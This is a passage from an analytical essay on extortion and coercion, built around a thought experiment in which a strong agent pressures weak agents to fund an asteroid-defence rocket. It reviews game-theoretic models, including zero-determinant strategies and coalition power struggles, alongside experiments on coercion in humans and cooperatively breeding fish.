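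*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that an updateless agent might refuse to extort anyone for a similar reason, because it could just as easily have been the target. According to the essay, this reasoning holds only if the agent's decision is closely linked to the decisions of others. An agent that knows it is strong and sees no such link has little reason to care what it would have agreed to before it knew.

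A tax for asteroid defence does well on all three baselines if the mission would otherwise lack money and the tax takes no more than a fair share. It does worse on the first baseline if a rich state would have paid anyway, though people might still owe the tax. Forethought notes that even democratic governments make people pay for public goods whether or not they value them. Someone who worships the asteroid would be worse off under the tax, but might have accepted it before knowing what they would worship.

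Laws that punish people for failing to rescue others raise the same question. *Factors of extortion scenarios* observes that such a law is technically extortion if a selfish passer-by would normally walk on. Most people still have reason to support it, because they might one day be the one drowning. Suppose a rescue leaves the passer-by worse off by 1 unit and the drowning person better off by 50. Someone who is equally likely to be either person gains 24.5 units on average from a law that makes the passer-by help.

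If a law like this applied to the asteroid case, it would first require the strong agent to act when that agent has 150 units, because the agent could save everyone by itself. Spending 100 units is far more than most rescue laws would require of a passer-by, although the strong agent would also be saving its own life. With 60 units, the strong agent couldn't save everyone alone, so the law would have to require everyone to contribute a share, as a tax does.

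## How the number of agents changes the result

With ten weak agents, the strong agent can kill one to frighten the others, but the weak agents can also resist together. With only one weak agent, neither is possible. Killing it would gain the strong agent nothing, so the weak agent can usually refuse to contribute, and it is even safer if the mission needs its skills.

Each extra weak agent adds a contribution that the strong agent can protect by punishing a refusal. As before, the table assumes that the other weak agents stop contributing after an unpunished refusal, that each killing directly reduces the strong agent's payoff by 5, and that the strong agent values its survival at 1,000.

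| Weak agents | Payments that killing one refuser protects | Largest fall in its own chance of survival that the strong agent would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None |
| 2 | 10 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.085 |
| 22 | 210 | 0.205 |

Killing the state that employs the guidance engineers lowers the strong agent's chance of survival by 0.2. This keeps the state safe when there are ten weak agents, but not when there are 22, because the strong agent would then lose 205 units by killing it and protect 210.

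This happens only if the strong agent still demands 10 units from each of them, collecting 220 units for a rocket that costs 100. If it collects only the 100 units it needs, the payments at stake never reach 100, and the engineers' state stays safe however many others there are. Smaller demands do make each agent more willing to pay. With twenty agents and a demand of 5 units, a 10% chance of death is enough, compared with 20% for a demand of 10.

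More agents can also mean more substitutes. Suppose the rocket needs a guidance system, and each state with a suitable team has an independent 80% chance of finishing one in time.

| States with a team | Chance that at least one finishes | Cost to the strong agent of killing one of these states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 805 |
| 2 | 96% | 165 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 37 |

With 90 units of other payments at stake, the strong agent can credibly threaten these states once there are three of them. A state with rare skills therefore has a selfish reason not to train its neighbours' engineers, even though training them would make the rocket more likely to work.

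The ten weak states could remove the audience by merging into a federation with 150 units and lives worth 500 in total. But the federation, unlike any of the ten states, would buy the rocket alone, since the cost of 100 is much less than 500. The strong agent could then hold back and hope that the federation pays first, so the two would be in a game of chicken.

Weak agents also benefit from uniting in another way. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) compares a hegemon pressuring private firms with one pressuring their government. The hegemon can exploit the gap between what an action costs a firm and what it is worth to the hegemon. It loses some of this advantage when it deals with the government, though the government may be able to influence firms that the hegemon can't easily reach. Suppose the strong agent asks each weak state where its neighbours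 hide their money, and a state that answers loses 1 unit while its neighbours lose 10. A separate state might sell the information cheaply because it counts only its own loss, but a federation would count the total loss of 11.

A strong agent with more targets must also do more monitoring. If monitoring each target takes 3 units, monitoring 34 takes 102, which is more than the rocket costs. The agent can still profit by demanding 10 units from each target, but then it takes far more than the mission needs. Monitoring is easy when targets pay into a public account, but much harder when the agent must judge whether hundreds of engineers are doing their best.

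### One missile and ten targets

A strong agent with a single missile can kill only one weak agent, but it may still be able to make all ten pay. It will buy the rocket itself if necessary, so the asteroid is sure to be stopped. The weak agents are certain that it will fire at somebody who refuses, and they have no way to commit to acting together.

The strong agent could threaten to kill one refuser at random. If *m* agents refuse, each has a 1/*m* chance of dying and expects to lose 50/*m*.

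| Agents that refuse | Expected loss for each refuser | Loss from paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 8.3 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 |

Once more than five agents refuse, refusing is better than paying. (If a dead agent's 15 unspent units also counted as a loss, it would take seven.) The two stable outcomes are that everyone pays, because nobody wants to be the only refuser, or that everyone refuses, because each agent then expects to lose only 5, which is less than the 10 it would pay. Any mix of payers and refusers moves toward one of these outcomes.

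This threat gets weaker as the number of targets grows. With four weak agents, an agent that refuses always expects to lose at least 12.5, so all four contribute. With ten, an agent should refuse if it thinks each of the others is more than about 50% likely to refuse. With twenty, that threshold drops to about 25%.

A published list works much better than a random threat. The strong agent numbers the weak agents from one to ten and announces that it will kill the first refuser on the list. Agent 1 will die if it refuses, whatever the others do, so it contributes. Agent 2 can work this out and knows that it will be the first refuser if it refuses, so it contributes too. The same reasoning applies to every agent down the list, so all ten contribute and the strong agent still has its missile. In theory, the list works just as well on a hundred agents, whereas a random threat would need 21 missiles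 to rule out the outcome where all hundred refuse.

The weak agents would lose less in total by refusing together, since one life is worth 50 and their contributions add up to 100. Before they see the list, all ten would agree to a pact to refuse, because a one-in-ten chance of being agent 1 gives each an expected loss of only 5. Once they see the list, agent 1 wants to leave the pact, and then agent 2 does, so a binding pact would have to be made before the list is revealed.

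The list is the answer to a known puzzle in which a guard with one bullet must stop a crowd of prisoners from escaping. A reader in the Boing Boing forum discussion *One bullet, 100 prisoners* suggests giving every prisoner the number 1 and threatening to shoot the first who reveals it, so that nobody has to reason about anyone else. This depends on secrecy, and it would be hard to keep ten governments from comparing their numbers.

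Police forces face a version of the same problem when they can't arrest everyone. *Insurance Fraud in Korea, Its Seriousness, and Policy Implications* summarises Mark Kleiman's answer, "dynamic concentration", in which the authorities warn potential offenders and then punish a few quickly and heavily, instead of spreading punishment at random. If this convinces enough people, violations tip from many to few. The random threat has a similar tipping point, because each remaining refuser's risk rises as others give in.

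A 20% chance that the strong agent will fire the missile is enough to make each agent on the list contribute, but every agent must also trust the reasoning of those ahead of it. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of refusing for reasons of its own. There is then a 37% chance that the missile will hit somebody ahead of agent 10, which is too low to make refusing worthwhile for agent 10. For agent 33 the chance is over 80%, so it and every agent after it refuse.

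The assumption about the rocket matters more. If the strong agent has only 60 units, agent 1 may expect the other nine to refuse and the mission to fail. Its own payment would then be wasted, so it has no clear reason to pay, and the chain never starts. A random threat can also fail. If four agents pay 10 each and the strong agent adds its 60, the six refusers each expect to lose 8.3 and have no reason to stop refusing. The four must keep paying because the mission would fail if any of them stopped. The strong agent therefore pays its full 60 units, as it might have without a threat.

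### Coalitions against the strong agent

No weak agent can destroy the strong one by itself, but enough of them together might. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, study power struggles inside juntas, and their formula for fights also fits this case. If the attackers have combined strength *a* and the defenders have *d*, the attackers win with probability

*a*^α / (*a*^α + *d*^α).

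The higher α is, the more reliably the stronger side wins. Suppose α is 4 and the strong agent is as strong as twelve weak ones. Suppose also that a rebellion costs each weak agent 5 units, that losing is fatal, and that winning rebels capture the strong agent's 150 units, buy the rocket and share what is left.

| Weak agents | Chance of winning | Each one's payoff if they win | Chance needed to make rebelling better than paying 10 |
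|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 65 | 85% |
| 15 | 71% | 63.3 | 87% |
| 20 | 89% | 62.5 | 88% |

Only the group of twenty has a good enough chance, and it is barely enough. If the strong agent asked them for 5 units each instead of 10, they would need a 96% chance and would rather pay. A strong agent facing many weak ones therefore has to keep its demands modest, even if it could easily defeat any one of them.

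Rebellion also has a free-rider problem. The twentieth rebel raises the chance of victory by about two percentage points, which is worth 1.4 units to it, but it gives up 5 to join, so it does better by leaving the fighting to the other nineteen.

Even rebels who expect to win have to consider what their allies will do next. Polborn and Polborn build on a model by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin in which the stronger side always wins and the winners can then turn on each other. One of their examples is a junta whose four members have strengths of 20, 11, 7 and 3. The three weaker members could remove the strongest, since together they have 21. But the member with 11 would then be stronger than the other two combined and could remove them. The members with 7 and 3 foresee this, so they leave the strongest member alone. No one will help the strongest member attack another either, because it could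 then remove everyone who remains, so the junta stays intact.

Polborn and Polborn find that this kind of stability is fragile when the outcome of a fight is uncertain. In their model, each of three members receives a share of the benefits equal to its share of the power, and a sole survivor gets everything. With α at 4 again, suppose the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. Together, the two weaker members have an 84% chance of beating the strongest, and each then has an even chance against the other. Each can therefore expect 42% of the benefits on average instead of 30%, so they attack, although both know they will then fight each other.

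If the shares are 25%, 35% and 40%, the weakest member would rather keep the peace, because joining an attack on the strongest would cut its expected share to 17%. But the middle member can attack the strongest without the weakest member's agreement. Once that happens, the weakest can expect only 16% if it stands aside and waits to fight the winner, so it joins the attack. The middle member's expected share rises from 35% to 66%.

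Polborn and Polborn compare such struggles with the one in the Soviet leadership after Lenin's death in 1924. Stalin sided with Kamenev and Zinoviev against Trotsky, broke with them and sided with Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, and then expelled those three from the politburo too.

The ten weak states in the asteroid example are equally strong, so none of them has to fear a single dominant partner, but they could still fear that six of them would turn on the other four. The asteroid gives them a reason to put this off, because a war among the winners before the launch could kill everyone. However, anything that keeps the winners at peace may also make the first attack more tempting. In one of Polborn and Polborn's examples, the shares are 10%, 40% and 50%, and nobody attacks as long as war destroys nothing. When war destroys part of the prize, the strongest member attacks the weakest, and the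 middle one stands aside because it knows that a fight between the two survivors would destroy too much for either to start it.

### One or many threateners

There may also be more than one strong agent. Armstrong's *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* separates four cases by the numbers of threateners and targets.

| Threateners | Targets | Armstrong's example | What he expects |
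|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | The United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War | No clear best behaviour; much depends on individual leaders |
| One | Many | A mafia selling "protection" | Extortion works well and is hard to resist |
| Many | One | A government that does not negotiate with terrorists | The target should resist, even at great cost |
| Many | Many | None | Several fairly stable outcomes, which are hard to predict |

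In the Cold War case, extortion and brinkmanship become the same thing, because neither side can leave and there is no obvious fallback if talks fail. When one government faces many terrorist groups, the government is the one with a reputation to protect, since giving in to one group encourages the rest. When there are many threateners and many targets, threateners want to look serious and targets want to look stubborn, so an attack may have little to do with its victim. One commenter doubted that these incentives explain everything, because France has paid ransoms where Israel has sent commandos, a difference the commenter attributed to national values.

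Armstrong expects extortion to work best in the asteroid example with one strong agent and ten weak ones. A second strong agent could make it fail. Suppose both strong agents demand 10 units from the same weak agent, and both are certain to kill it if it refuses. It has only 15 units, so it can't meet both demands. Meeting one would not save its life, so it meets neither. If they demanded 7.5 units each, it would meet both demands, but each strong agent would prefer the other to reduce its demand.

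When threats are less certain, the weak agent pays one strong agent and risks punishment from the other. Suppose each strong agent has an even chance of carrying out its threat. If the weak agent refuses both, it has a 25% chance of surviving, which is worth 12.5. Paying one raises that chance to 50% and is worth 15 after the payment. With only one strong agent and the same even chance of punishment, paying would be worth 40.

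A second strong agent would help the weak ones much more if each strong agent could protect a weak agent from the other. They could then undercut each other, as the rival hegemons do in the supplement to *A Framework for Geoeconomics*. One might offer protection for 10 units and its rival for 9, and they would keep lowering their offers until the price fell to the cost of providing protection.

Another of Armstrong's commenters noted that a trade deal can protect a target from further demands, because it commits the target to one partner and lets it refuse the others. Giving in to an extortionist, by contrast, leaves the target open to more demands. A weak agent might get the same protection as a trade deal offers by putting its 10 units straight into the rocket fund, where no other strong agent can take them.

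### Extortion in repeated games

If the danger recurs, an agent may be able to extort others without weapons. Suppose a group has to fund new interceptors every year. One member can base its contribution on what everyone did the year before, in a way that keeps the others' gains below its own.

Press and Dyson discovered that this is possible in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They called such rules zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the proof where the determinant of a matrix equals zero. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, extended the idea to groups of any size. A player using one of these strategies enforces the relation

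*O* = *sE* + (1 − *s*)*l*,

where *E* is its own average payoff over many rounds and *O* is the average payoff of everyone else. It chooses the baseline *l* and the slope *s* within certain limits, and the relation then holds whatever the others do. If *s* is 1, the two averages are equal and the strategy is fair. If *l* is what everyone gets when nobody contributes and *s* is between 0 and 1, the strategy is extortionate, because the others receive only the fraction *s* of whatever the extortioner gains above that level. Hilbe and colleagues call 1/*s* the extortion factor.

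They apply this to a public goods game in which each member either contributes 1 unit or keeps it. The game multiplies the total contribution by a factor *r* and divides the result equally among all members. For a group of four with *r* = 3, this is one extortionate strategy with *s* = 0.6:

| Others who contributed last round | Chance that the extortioner contributes if it kept its unit last round | Chance if it contributed last round |
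|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| 0 | 0% | 10% |

If the other three agents always contribute, the extortioner contributes in only one round out of nine. It averages 2.22 and they each average 1.33, exactly 0.6 times as much. All four would get 2 each if everyone contributed. If the other three stop contributing, the extortioner soon stops too and everyone gets 0, so the three do best as a group if they keep contributing.

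However, each of the three agents has an individual incentive to free-ride, because its payoff rises from 1.33 to 1.56 if it stops contributing while the other two continue. The three agents' average payoff then falls to 0.89 and the extortioner's to 1.48. The ratio is still 0.6, but the strategy controls only the average and cannot single out the free-rider. A death threat works on each weak agent separately, so it is much better at stopping free-riding.

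A larger group also limits how much one player can extort. In this game, the highest extortion factor for a single player in a group of *n* is

(*n* − 1)*r* / ((*n* − 1)*r* − *n*).

There is no limit if (*n* − 1)*r* is no greater than *n*.

| Group size | Highest extortion factor if *r* = 1.5 | Highest extortion factor if *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | No limit | Outside the model, which requires *r* < *n* |
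| 4 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

The factor falls because one member's contribution matters less to the others in a bigger group, especially when each unit the others contribute is worth more. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Public Goods Game* (Pan, Hao and colleagues, 2014) also studies pinning, where one player fixes the total payoff of all the others whatever they do. Pinning works only if the group or the multiplication factor is small. At *r* = 1.5 it works in groups of up to six, and at *r* = 3 it never works.

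Several extortioners can get past these limits by acting together. When Hilbe and colleagues let some members form an alliance that uses the same strategy, larger alliances could enforce more extreme inequality. In a group of ten with *r* = 3, their conditions give these limits:

| Members in the alliance | Highest extortion factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 6 |
| 7 | No limit |

The limit disappears when the alliance includes at least a fraction (*r* − 1)/*r* of the group, which is two-thirds here. An alliance of weak agents could use this against a strong agent that relied on their contributions, as long as the strong agent didn't respond with force.

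Hilbe and colleagues also studied the volunteer's dilemma, in which one contributor is enough to protect everyone. This game is closer to the asteroid case, and extortion is much weaker in it. Suppose eleven identical agents each value protection at 1,000 and a rocket costs 100. If one of them buys it, that agent gets 900 and the rest get 1,000. An extortioner that never contributes then gets 1,000 while the other ten average 990, and it cannot reduce their average further. It can therefore never guarantee itself more than about a 1% advantage. Large alliances also cannot extort without limit in this game.

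All of this assumes that the same players meet repeatedly and that nobody dies. Under these assumptions, large groups may encourage extortion even though each extortioner has less control. Chen, Wu and Wang (2021), in *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer games*, simulated populations in which players tend to copy those with higher payoffs. They compared extortionate strategies with generous ones, which answer cooperation with cooperation and punish defection only mildly. Generous players could win out over players who never contribute when groups were small and the population was large enough, but generous players always disappeared in groups of ten. Extortioners competing against players who always contribute took over only very small populations when groups were small, but took over populations of any size when groups were large.

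An extortioner needs others who contribute. When two extortioners meet, each waits for the other to give more, and a group of only extortioners ends up at the baseline, where nobody contributes.

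## What experiments with people and animals show

Most experiments include either a shared danger or a player who can harm the others, but not both, so they test only part of the dominant agent's situation.

### A shared danger but no threats

*Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which 630 students at German universities played a collective-risk game. Each player started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a "climate account" in each of ten rounds. The group had to raise half of its money, an average of €20 per player. If it succeeded, the players kept whatever they had not contributed, and if it failed, they had a 90% chance of losing that too. Each group played three games, with a new €40 per player each time.

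Fifteen groups had six players and a target of €120, and another fifteen had 18 players and a target of €360. The last fifteen also had 18 players and a target of €360, but were split into six "countries" of three players, each with a representative who decided what the country gave. The computer picked the representatives for the first game, and their countries could re-elect or replace them before each of the other two games.

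The researchers called players who gave at least €20 fair and those who gave less selfish. All but one of the 135 games had selfish players. In one group of six, three selfish players gave €44 between them instead of €60, and the three fair players covered the missing €16. The group reached its target, but the selfish players kept about €25 each and the fair ones about €15.

Milinski and colleagues call the selfish players extortioners because these players behave much like someone using a zero-determinant strategy. Suppose one of six players always gives half of the others' average contribution in the previous round. The other five can still reach the target by giving about €21.80 each, which leaves each of them €18.20. If they give nothing, each can expect to keep only €4. Even if the sixth player gave nothing, the five would do better to give €24 each, which would reach the target and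 leave each of them €16.

However, no player in this game can threaten to harm anyone. A selfish player can only let the group fail, and then loses along with everyone else. The extortion, which the researchers call "implicit", consists of steadily contributing too little while others make up the difference. In the asteroid example, the selfish players are most like the weak agents who wait for the strong agent to buy the rocket, and the fair players are in the strong agent's position. The experiment tests whether people will cover for free-riders to avoid a disaster, but not whether they will give in to a coercive threat.

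They often did cover for them. The table shows in how many of the 15 groups the fair players made up the whole shortfall.

| Type of group | First game | Second game | Third game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six players | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| 18 players | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Six representatives | 4 | 9 | 10 |

This adds up to 73 of the 135 games, or 54%. The share of groups that reached the target rose from 40% in the first game to 56% in the second and 67% in the third. Fair players gave more with each game, while selfish players did not. Milinski and colleagues think that many fair players learned to cooperate more in response to extortion. Fair players may also have simply learned what it takes to reach the target, and there are almost no games without selfish players to compare against.

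The groups of 18 showed no significant compensation. This agrees with the theory that one player has less power to extort a larger group. It also suggests that free-riders in a large group can rely less on others to replace what they withhold, because nobody in particular feels responsible for doing so.

The elections made the representatives less willing to contribute. Those whom voters re-elected after the first game had contributed less than those they voted out, and selfish representatives who won re-election stayed selfish in 34 of 42 cases. Even representatives picked at random by the computer contributed less than players who decided only for themselves. A weak state whose government has to face voters may therefore be harder to coerce than one whose ruler doesn't.

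Milinski and colleagues conclude that extortion helps to prevent dangerous climate change, but they compare extortioners with hypothetical selfish players who don't encourage anyone else to contribute. Groups of representatives, where selfish players were most common, raised less of their target and took home less money than groups of six ordinary players.

### A player who can replace the others

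People tolerate less extortion when they lose little by resisting it. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched people with either an extortionate or a generous partner in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The extortioners beat every opponent but earned less than the generous partners did. People refused to cooperate fully with the extortioners, even though this reduced their own earnings too. Milinski and colleagues suggest that players tolerate more extortion in the collective-risk game because resistance there endangers everything they have.

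One player can gain much more by extortion if it can replace its partners. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), a randomly chosen central player played a Prisoner's Dilemma with each of two partners for 60 rounds. Each player in a pair earned 30 cents if both cooperated and 10 cents if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got 50 cents. In 17 groups, the central player had to keep the same partners. In the other 29, a third partner sat out and earned nothing, and every ten rounds the central player could replace one of the active partners with the one sitting out.

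The researchers counted a central player as an extortioner if the player cooperated at least 10% less than their partners and their least cooperative partner earned less than their most cooperative one, so that partners still gained by cooperating. Only one of the 17 central players who could not replace partners was an extortioner, compared with 13 of the 29 who could.

| Group | Central player's earnings per game (cents) | Partner's earnings per game (cents) |
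|---|---|---|
| No power to replace partners | 20.7 | 18.8 |
| Power to replace, all groups | 24.3 | 19.4 |
| Power to replace, extortioners | 27.1 | 16.1 |
| Power to replace, others | 22.1 | 22.1 |

Extortion mostly moved money from partners to extortioners. Together, an extortioner and a partner earned 43.2 cents per game, compared with 44.2 cents in groups whose central player had the same power but did not use it to extort. When the strong agent has 150 units, its threat also merely shifts resources.

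Central players replaced about half of the partners who had cooperated in no more than half of the rounds, but only 17% of those who had cooperated more. A few partners tried to resist an extortioner and usually soon had to sit out. Questionnaires suggest that many of those replaced regretted it by the end.

In the experiment, the powerful central player can replace any partner who refuses and loses nothing by sending one out, so the threat is easy to believe. The same is true when several states have teams that could build the guidance system. The players face no common danger, and the experiment doesn't test threats against a partner who can't be replaced. Of the 29 central players who could have used their power to extort their partners, 16 did not.

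### Demands and punishment

Andrighetto and Grieco (2020), in *Peer effects on compliance with extortive requests*, studied explicit demands with 171 students in Rome. The students played ten rounds in groups of three. Two players earned tokens by answering quiz questions, and the third saw how much each had earned and asked for some of it. Each of the two decided how much to hand over, and the demander could then punish them by cancelling up to three of their questions in the next round, for 10 tokens each. The punishment also reduced what the demander could collect later, as killing a useful helper would, though to a lesser extent.

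Demanders asked for between 32% and 48% of what the others had earned, depending on the version of the game, and asked for the most when they had no income. Victims handed over only about a third of what demanders asked for. By the paper's counts, demanders punished in about a third of cases, and victims paid more after a punishment. In the final round, when no punishment was possible, victims handed over 17.5% of the request. This is the last-target problem in practice, except that payments did not fall to zero in the final round or collapse in earlier rounds.

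In one version, each victim also learned what the other had paid in the round before. Those who saw the other pay at least 30% of the request paid 47% on average, and those who saw less paid 23%. Punishment no longer had a detectable effect. So a public demand to all ten weak agents helps the strong agent if the first few comply, but if they refuse, the others may refuse too, even after a punishment.

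Andrighetto and Grieco describe an experiment by Bolle, Breitmoser and Schlächter in which players with the power to punish did so more often and more severely as they gained experience, and most of their victims complied. Backward reasoning predicts the opposite, that nobody will punish or pay. Andrighetto and Grieco also describe an experiment in which a senior and a junior worker had to finish a project together. The more effort the junior made, the less the senior needed to make. The senior could tell the junior how hard to work, and a junior who disobeyed risked punishment. Seniors systematically exploited juniors, especially when the two did not have the same information. The seniors' motive is very close to the strong agent's, because each wants somebody else to do its share. The worst possible outcome in these experiments was a smaller payment, so they cannot show how people respond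 to a threat of death.

### Do those who can punish also contribute?

Giving one player more power to punish does not reliably make the other cooperate. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, paired strong players with weak ones in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where players could punish each other. Players who had refused to cooperate were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Punishing them as well had no added benefit, and in some circumstances made them more likely to refuse again and to retaliate. With only two players there is no audience, so the result fits the argument that a strong agent gains little by punishing a single weak one. It is weaker evidence about a strong agent whose targets can't strike back.

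Powerful players can be good contributors when the group chooses them. In one public goods experiment, members of five-person groups could transfer their power to punish to one another before each round. They gave it mainly to people who had contributed more than average and had already punished free-riders. Contributions held up over 20 rounds, and the powerful members earned less than the group average because punishing cost them money. When the experimenters imposed the same transfers on other groups, contributions declined.

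The ten weak agents never chose the strong agent, so it is more like the central players who were put in charge by chance, nearly half of whom became extortioners. The weak agents might do better if they could transfer the power to punish to a state that had already contributed its share, but the strong agent would have to give up that power.

### Selling protection from someone else's threat

A leader can also collect payments because of a danger it did not create. In *External Threat as Coercion*, Emanuelson and Willer compare a coercer who makes its own threats with one who sells protection from an outsider. Five targets each received 10 points per round and could give some of them to the coercer. In the direct version, the coercer could punish up to two targets for 1 point each. In the indirect version, a raider could take everything one or two targets still had, and the coercer could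 pay 1 point to stop each raid.

In some groups, the targets had to outbid each other, which the researchers call a strong structure. Unless all five offered 9 points, the coercer or the raider took everything from one or two targets, and in the direct version the coercer picked those who had offered least. In a weak structure, the targets could bargain with the coercer and hope for leniency. When the coercer itself punished a target in this structure, it destroyed the target's points without gaining them, so it lost 1 point by carrying out a threat. The table shows how many points the average target gave up.

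| Structure | Coercer's own threat | Raider's threat |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (targets outbid each other) | 8.50 | 8.45 |
| Weak (targets bargain) | 5.39 | 4.02 |

The top row supports the idea that a strong agent with few missiles can still coerce many targets. Two punishments were enough to make five people give up most of what they had, because nobody wanted to make one of the lowest offers. A computer played the coercer in both cases and always followed its rule, so the results show how people respond to a threat that is certain to be carried out. When people played the coercer in an earlier direct version, they collected almost as much, 8.41 points. But they profited whenever they punished someone, as the strong agent does when it seizes resources. A strong agent that can only kill has less reason to carry out its threat.

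The direct threat in the bottom row better tests whether a threat is credible, because the coercer only lost by carrying it out. Targets still gave up more than half of their points. The same people played many rounds, so the coercer may have gained from a reputation for punishing, but the experiment did not separate this from other reasons for giving up points.

To predict the results in the bottom row, Emanuelson and Willer compare how strongly each side resists a payment of *x*. A side's resistance is the distance between *x* and its best possible outcome, divided by the distance between *x* and what it gets if talks fail. The two should agree where their resistance is equal. For the coercer's own threat this gives

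(9 − *x*) / (*x* + 1) = *x* / (10 − *x*),

so *x* is 4.5. With a raider, the coercer loses nothing if talks fail, and it won't offer protection for less than 2 points. The equation becomes

(9 − *x*) / *x* = (*x* − 2) / (10 − *x*),

and *x* rises to about 5.3. The outside threat should therefore have brought in more, but it brought in less. The researchers suggest that the raider may have seemed less real to the targets, or that they hoped to escape because the coercer did not control the raids. They did not test either explanation.

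An asteroid is also an outside threat, but the strong agent cannot sell protection from it in the same way because, unlike the coercer in the experiment, the agent would die along with any targets it left unprotected.

A dominant agent may still exaggerate the danger. *Who Cries Wolf, and When?* (Barclay and Benard, 2013) reports three studies using a cooperative game in which players could pay to make a threat to their group look worse than it was. Players did this more when they held a privileged position, particularly when others were competing for it. The exaggeration led the others to cooperate more, and the privileged players kept their positions. Players who cooperated less exaggerated more. Emanuelson and Willer mention a possible case outside the laboratory. On the Pacific island of Futuna, two chiefdoms fought for centuries, to the benefit of both chiefs. The conflict was so evenly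 balanced that the archaeologists who studied it doubted whether it was real.

The privileged players in these studies could not punish anyone, so the studies test only whether people will use a shared danger to get others to contribute. A strong agent that relies on death threats could exaggerate how terrible the asteroid is, but exaggerating the chance that the mission will fail would weaken its threats.

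### Helpers that pay to stay

Some animals face a threat closer to the one the strong agent makes. In cooperatively breeding species, a dominant pair usually produces most of the young, and subordinates help raise them. According to the pay-to-stay hypothesis, dominants tolerate helpers that work and attack or evict those that don't. In the cichlid *Neolamprologus pulcher*, a small fish from Lake Tanganyika, a helper that leaves its group has a high risk of dying, so eviction can be fatal.

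The best experimental test comes from Zöttl, Schreier and Taborsky (2023), in *Coercion promotes alloparental care in cooperative breeders*. They set up 17 groups of this cichlid, each with a male, a female and one much smaller helper. After the female had laid eggs, they covered the nest with mesh for 30 minutes. In some trials the mesh kept out all the fish, so the helper could not tend the eggs. In others only the helper could swim through it. For the next 20 minutes the helper always had access to the eggs. The breeders were either free to attack the helper or shut in clear cylinders, where the helper could see them but they couldn't touch it. Each group went through all four combinations, making 68 trials.

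When the helper could not work, the male attacked it almost three times as often as when it could, and the female almost twice as often. The helper also made about two-thirds more submissive displays. Afterwards, helpers that had been prevented from working spent more time fanning water over the eggs, which takes a lot of energy, but only if the breeders could reach them. They also cleaned the eggs, which takes less energy, about 70% more often, whether or not the breeders could reach them.

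Breeders had attacked idle helpers before both kinds of trial, so the memory of those attacks was not enough to make helpers do the harder work; the breeders had to be able to attack again. But breeders that could attack could bite the helper as well as frighten it, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a threat from that of actual punishment. It also did not measure eviction, and because each group had only one helper, it could not show whether attacking one helper affects how others behave.

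The breeders' restraint is easier to understand if they need the helper. Zöttl and colleagues note that breeders can rarely raise young alone where there are many predators. By biting a helper, a breeder gets more work out of it without losing it, much as an embargo might put pressure on the engineers' state without destroying its team. Groups in areas with many predators also have relatively more large helpers. The researchers think this may be because breeders can demand more when leaving is more dangerous. In an earlier experiment, large helpers dug less for their group when they had a safe place nearby to breed on their own.

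Punishment and extra work do not always go together. Naef and Taborsky (2020), in *Commodity-specific punishment for experimentally induced defection in cooperatively breeding fish*, studied two tasks separately in 24 groups of the same cichlid. When the researchers stopped helpers from digging sand out of the shelter, breeders were about 50% more aggressive in the first six minutes afterwards. The helpers responded with more submissive displays but did not dig more, perhaps because the breeders would not let them into the shelter. When the researchers stopped helpers from defending the nest against an egg-eating fish, the breeders did not attack them more, but the helpers later defended the nest about 50% more.

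There were no eggs in these tanks, so the breeders had more use for digging than for defence. Perhaps breeders punish helpers only for withholding work that they need at the time. The helpers' extra defence may have been a way to avoid punishment, or it may have had nothing to do with the breeders. *Helpful Female Subordinate Cichlids Are More Likely to Reproduce* suggests that female helpers also work partly for access to a place where they can lay their own eggs. According to *Pay-to-stay drives the evolution of helping independent of kin selection*, kinship and the advantages of a larger group also shape helping in cichlids, so it is hard to tell how much of the helping is due to pay-to-stay.

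Observations of sociable weavers, African birds that build huge shared nests, offer some support from animals other than fish. *Sociable Weavers Increase Cooperative Nest Construction after Suffering Aggression* reports that birds tended to chase those that had been building less of the shared roof, and that the chased birds built more afterwards. The chased birds also stayed at the nest, so chasing was not the first step towards eviction.

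### When a threat of eviction works

An effective threat can be hard to observe because nobody has to carry it out. *The role of threats in animal cooperation* (Cant, 2010) reviews models of such hidden threats, including several that Cant developed with the biologist Johnstone. The models start from each animal's outside option, the best it can do if the group breaks up.

Suppose a dominant and a subordinate gain 100 by living together. The dominant would have 40 if it evicted the subordinate, and the subordinate would have 10 on its own. If their everyday struggles would leave the dominant with only 30, it does better to evict the subordinate. The threat of eviction is then credible, so the subordinate has to give up another 10 to stay. If the dominant would get 50 anyway, it would lose 10 by evicting the subordinate, so the subordinate can ignore the threat.

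Cant points out that the dominant animal doesn't need to commit itself to these threats, because it carries them out only when it gains by doing so. A human kidnapper can try to make a believable threat to do something pointless, but animals would find it hard to bind themselves this way. The models therefore support the third view of the asteroid problem for the engineers' state, which the strong agent has no immediate reason to kill.

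The clearest evidence of a hidden eviction threat comes from a coral-dwelling goby whose groups have a strict size order. When Wong and colleagues put two of these fish together, the larger one tolerated the smaller if their sizes differed greatly, but drove it out if the difference was less than in natural groups. In intact groups, subordinates stopped feeding as they approached the size at which the fish above them would probably evict them. They were reacting to a threat before the larger fish carried it out, which the experiments on cichlid helpers do not show.

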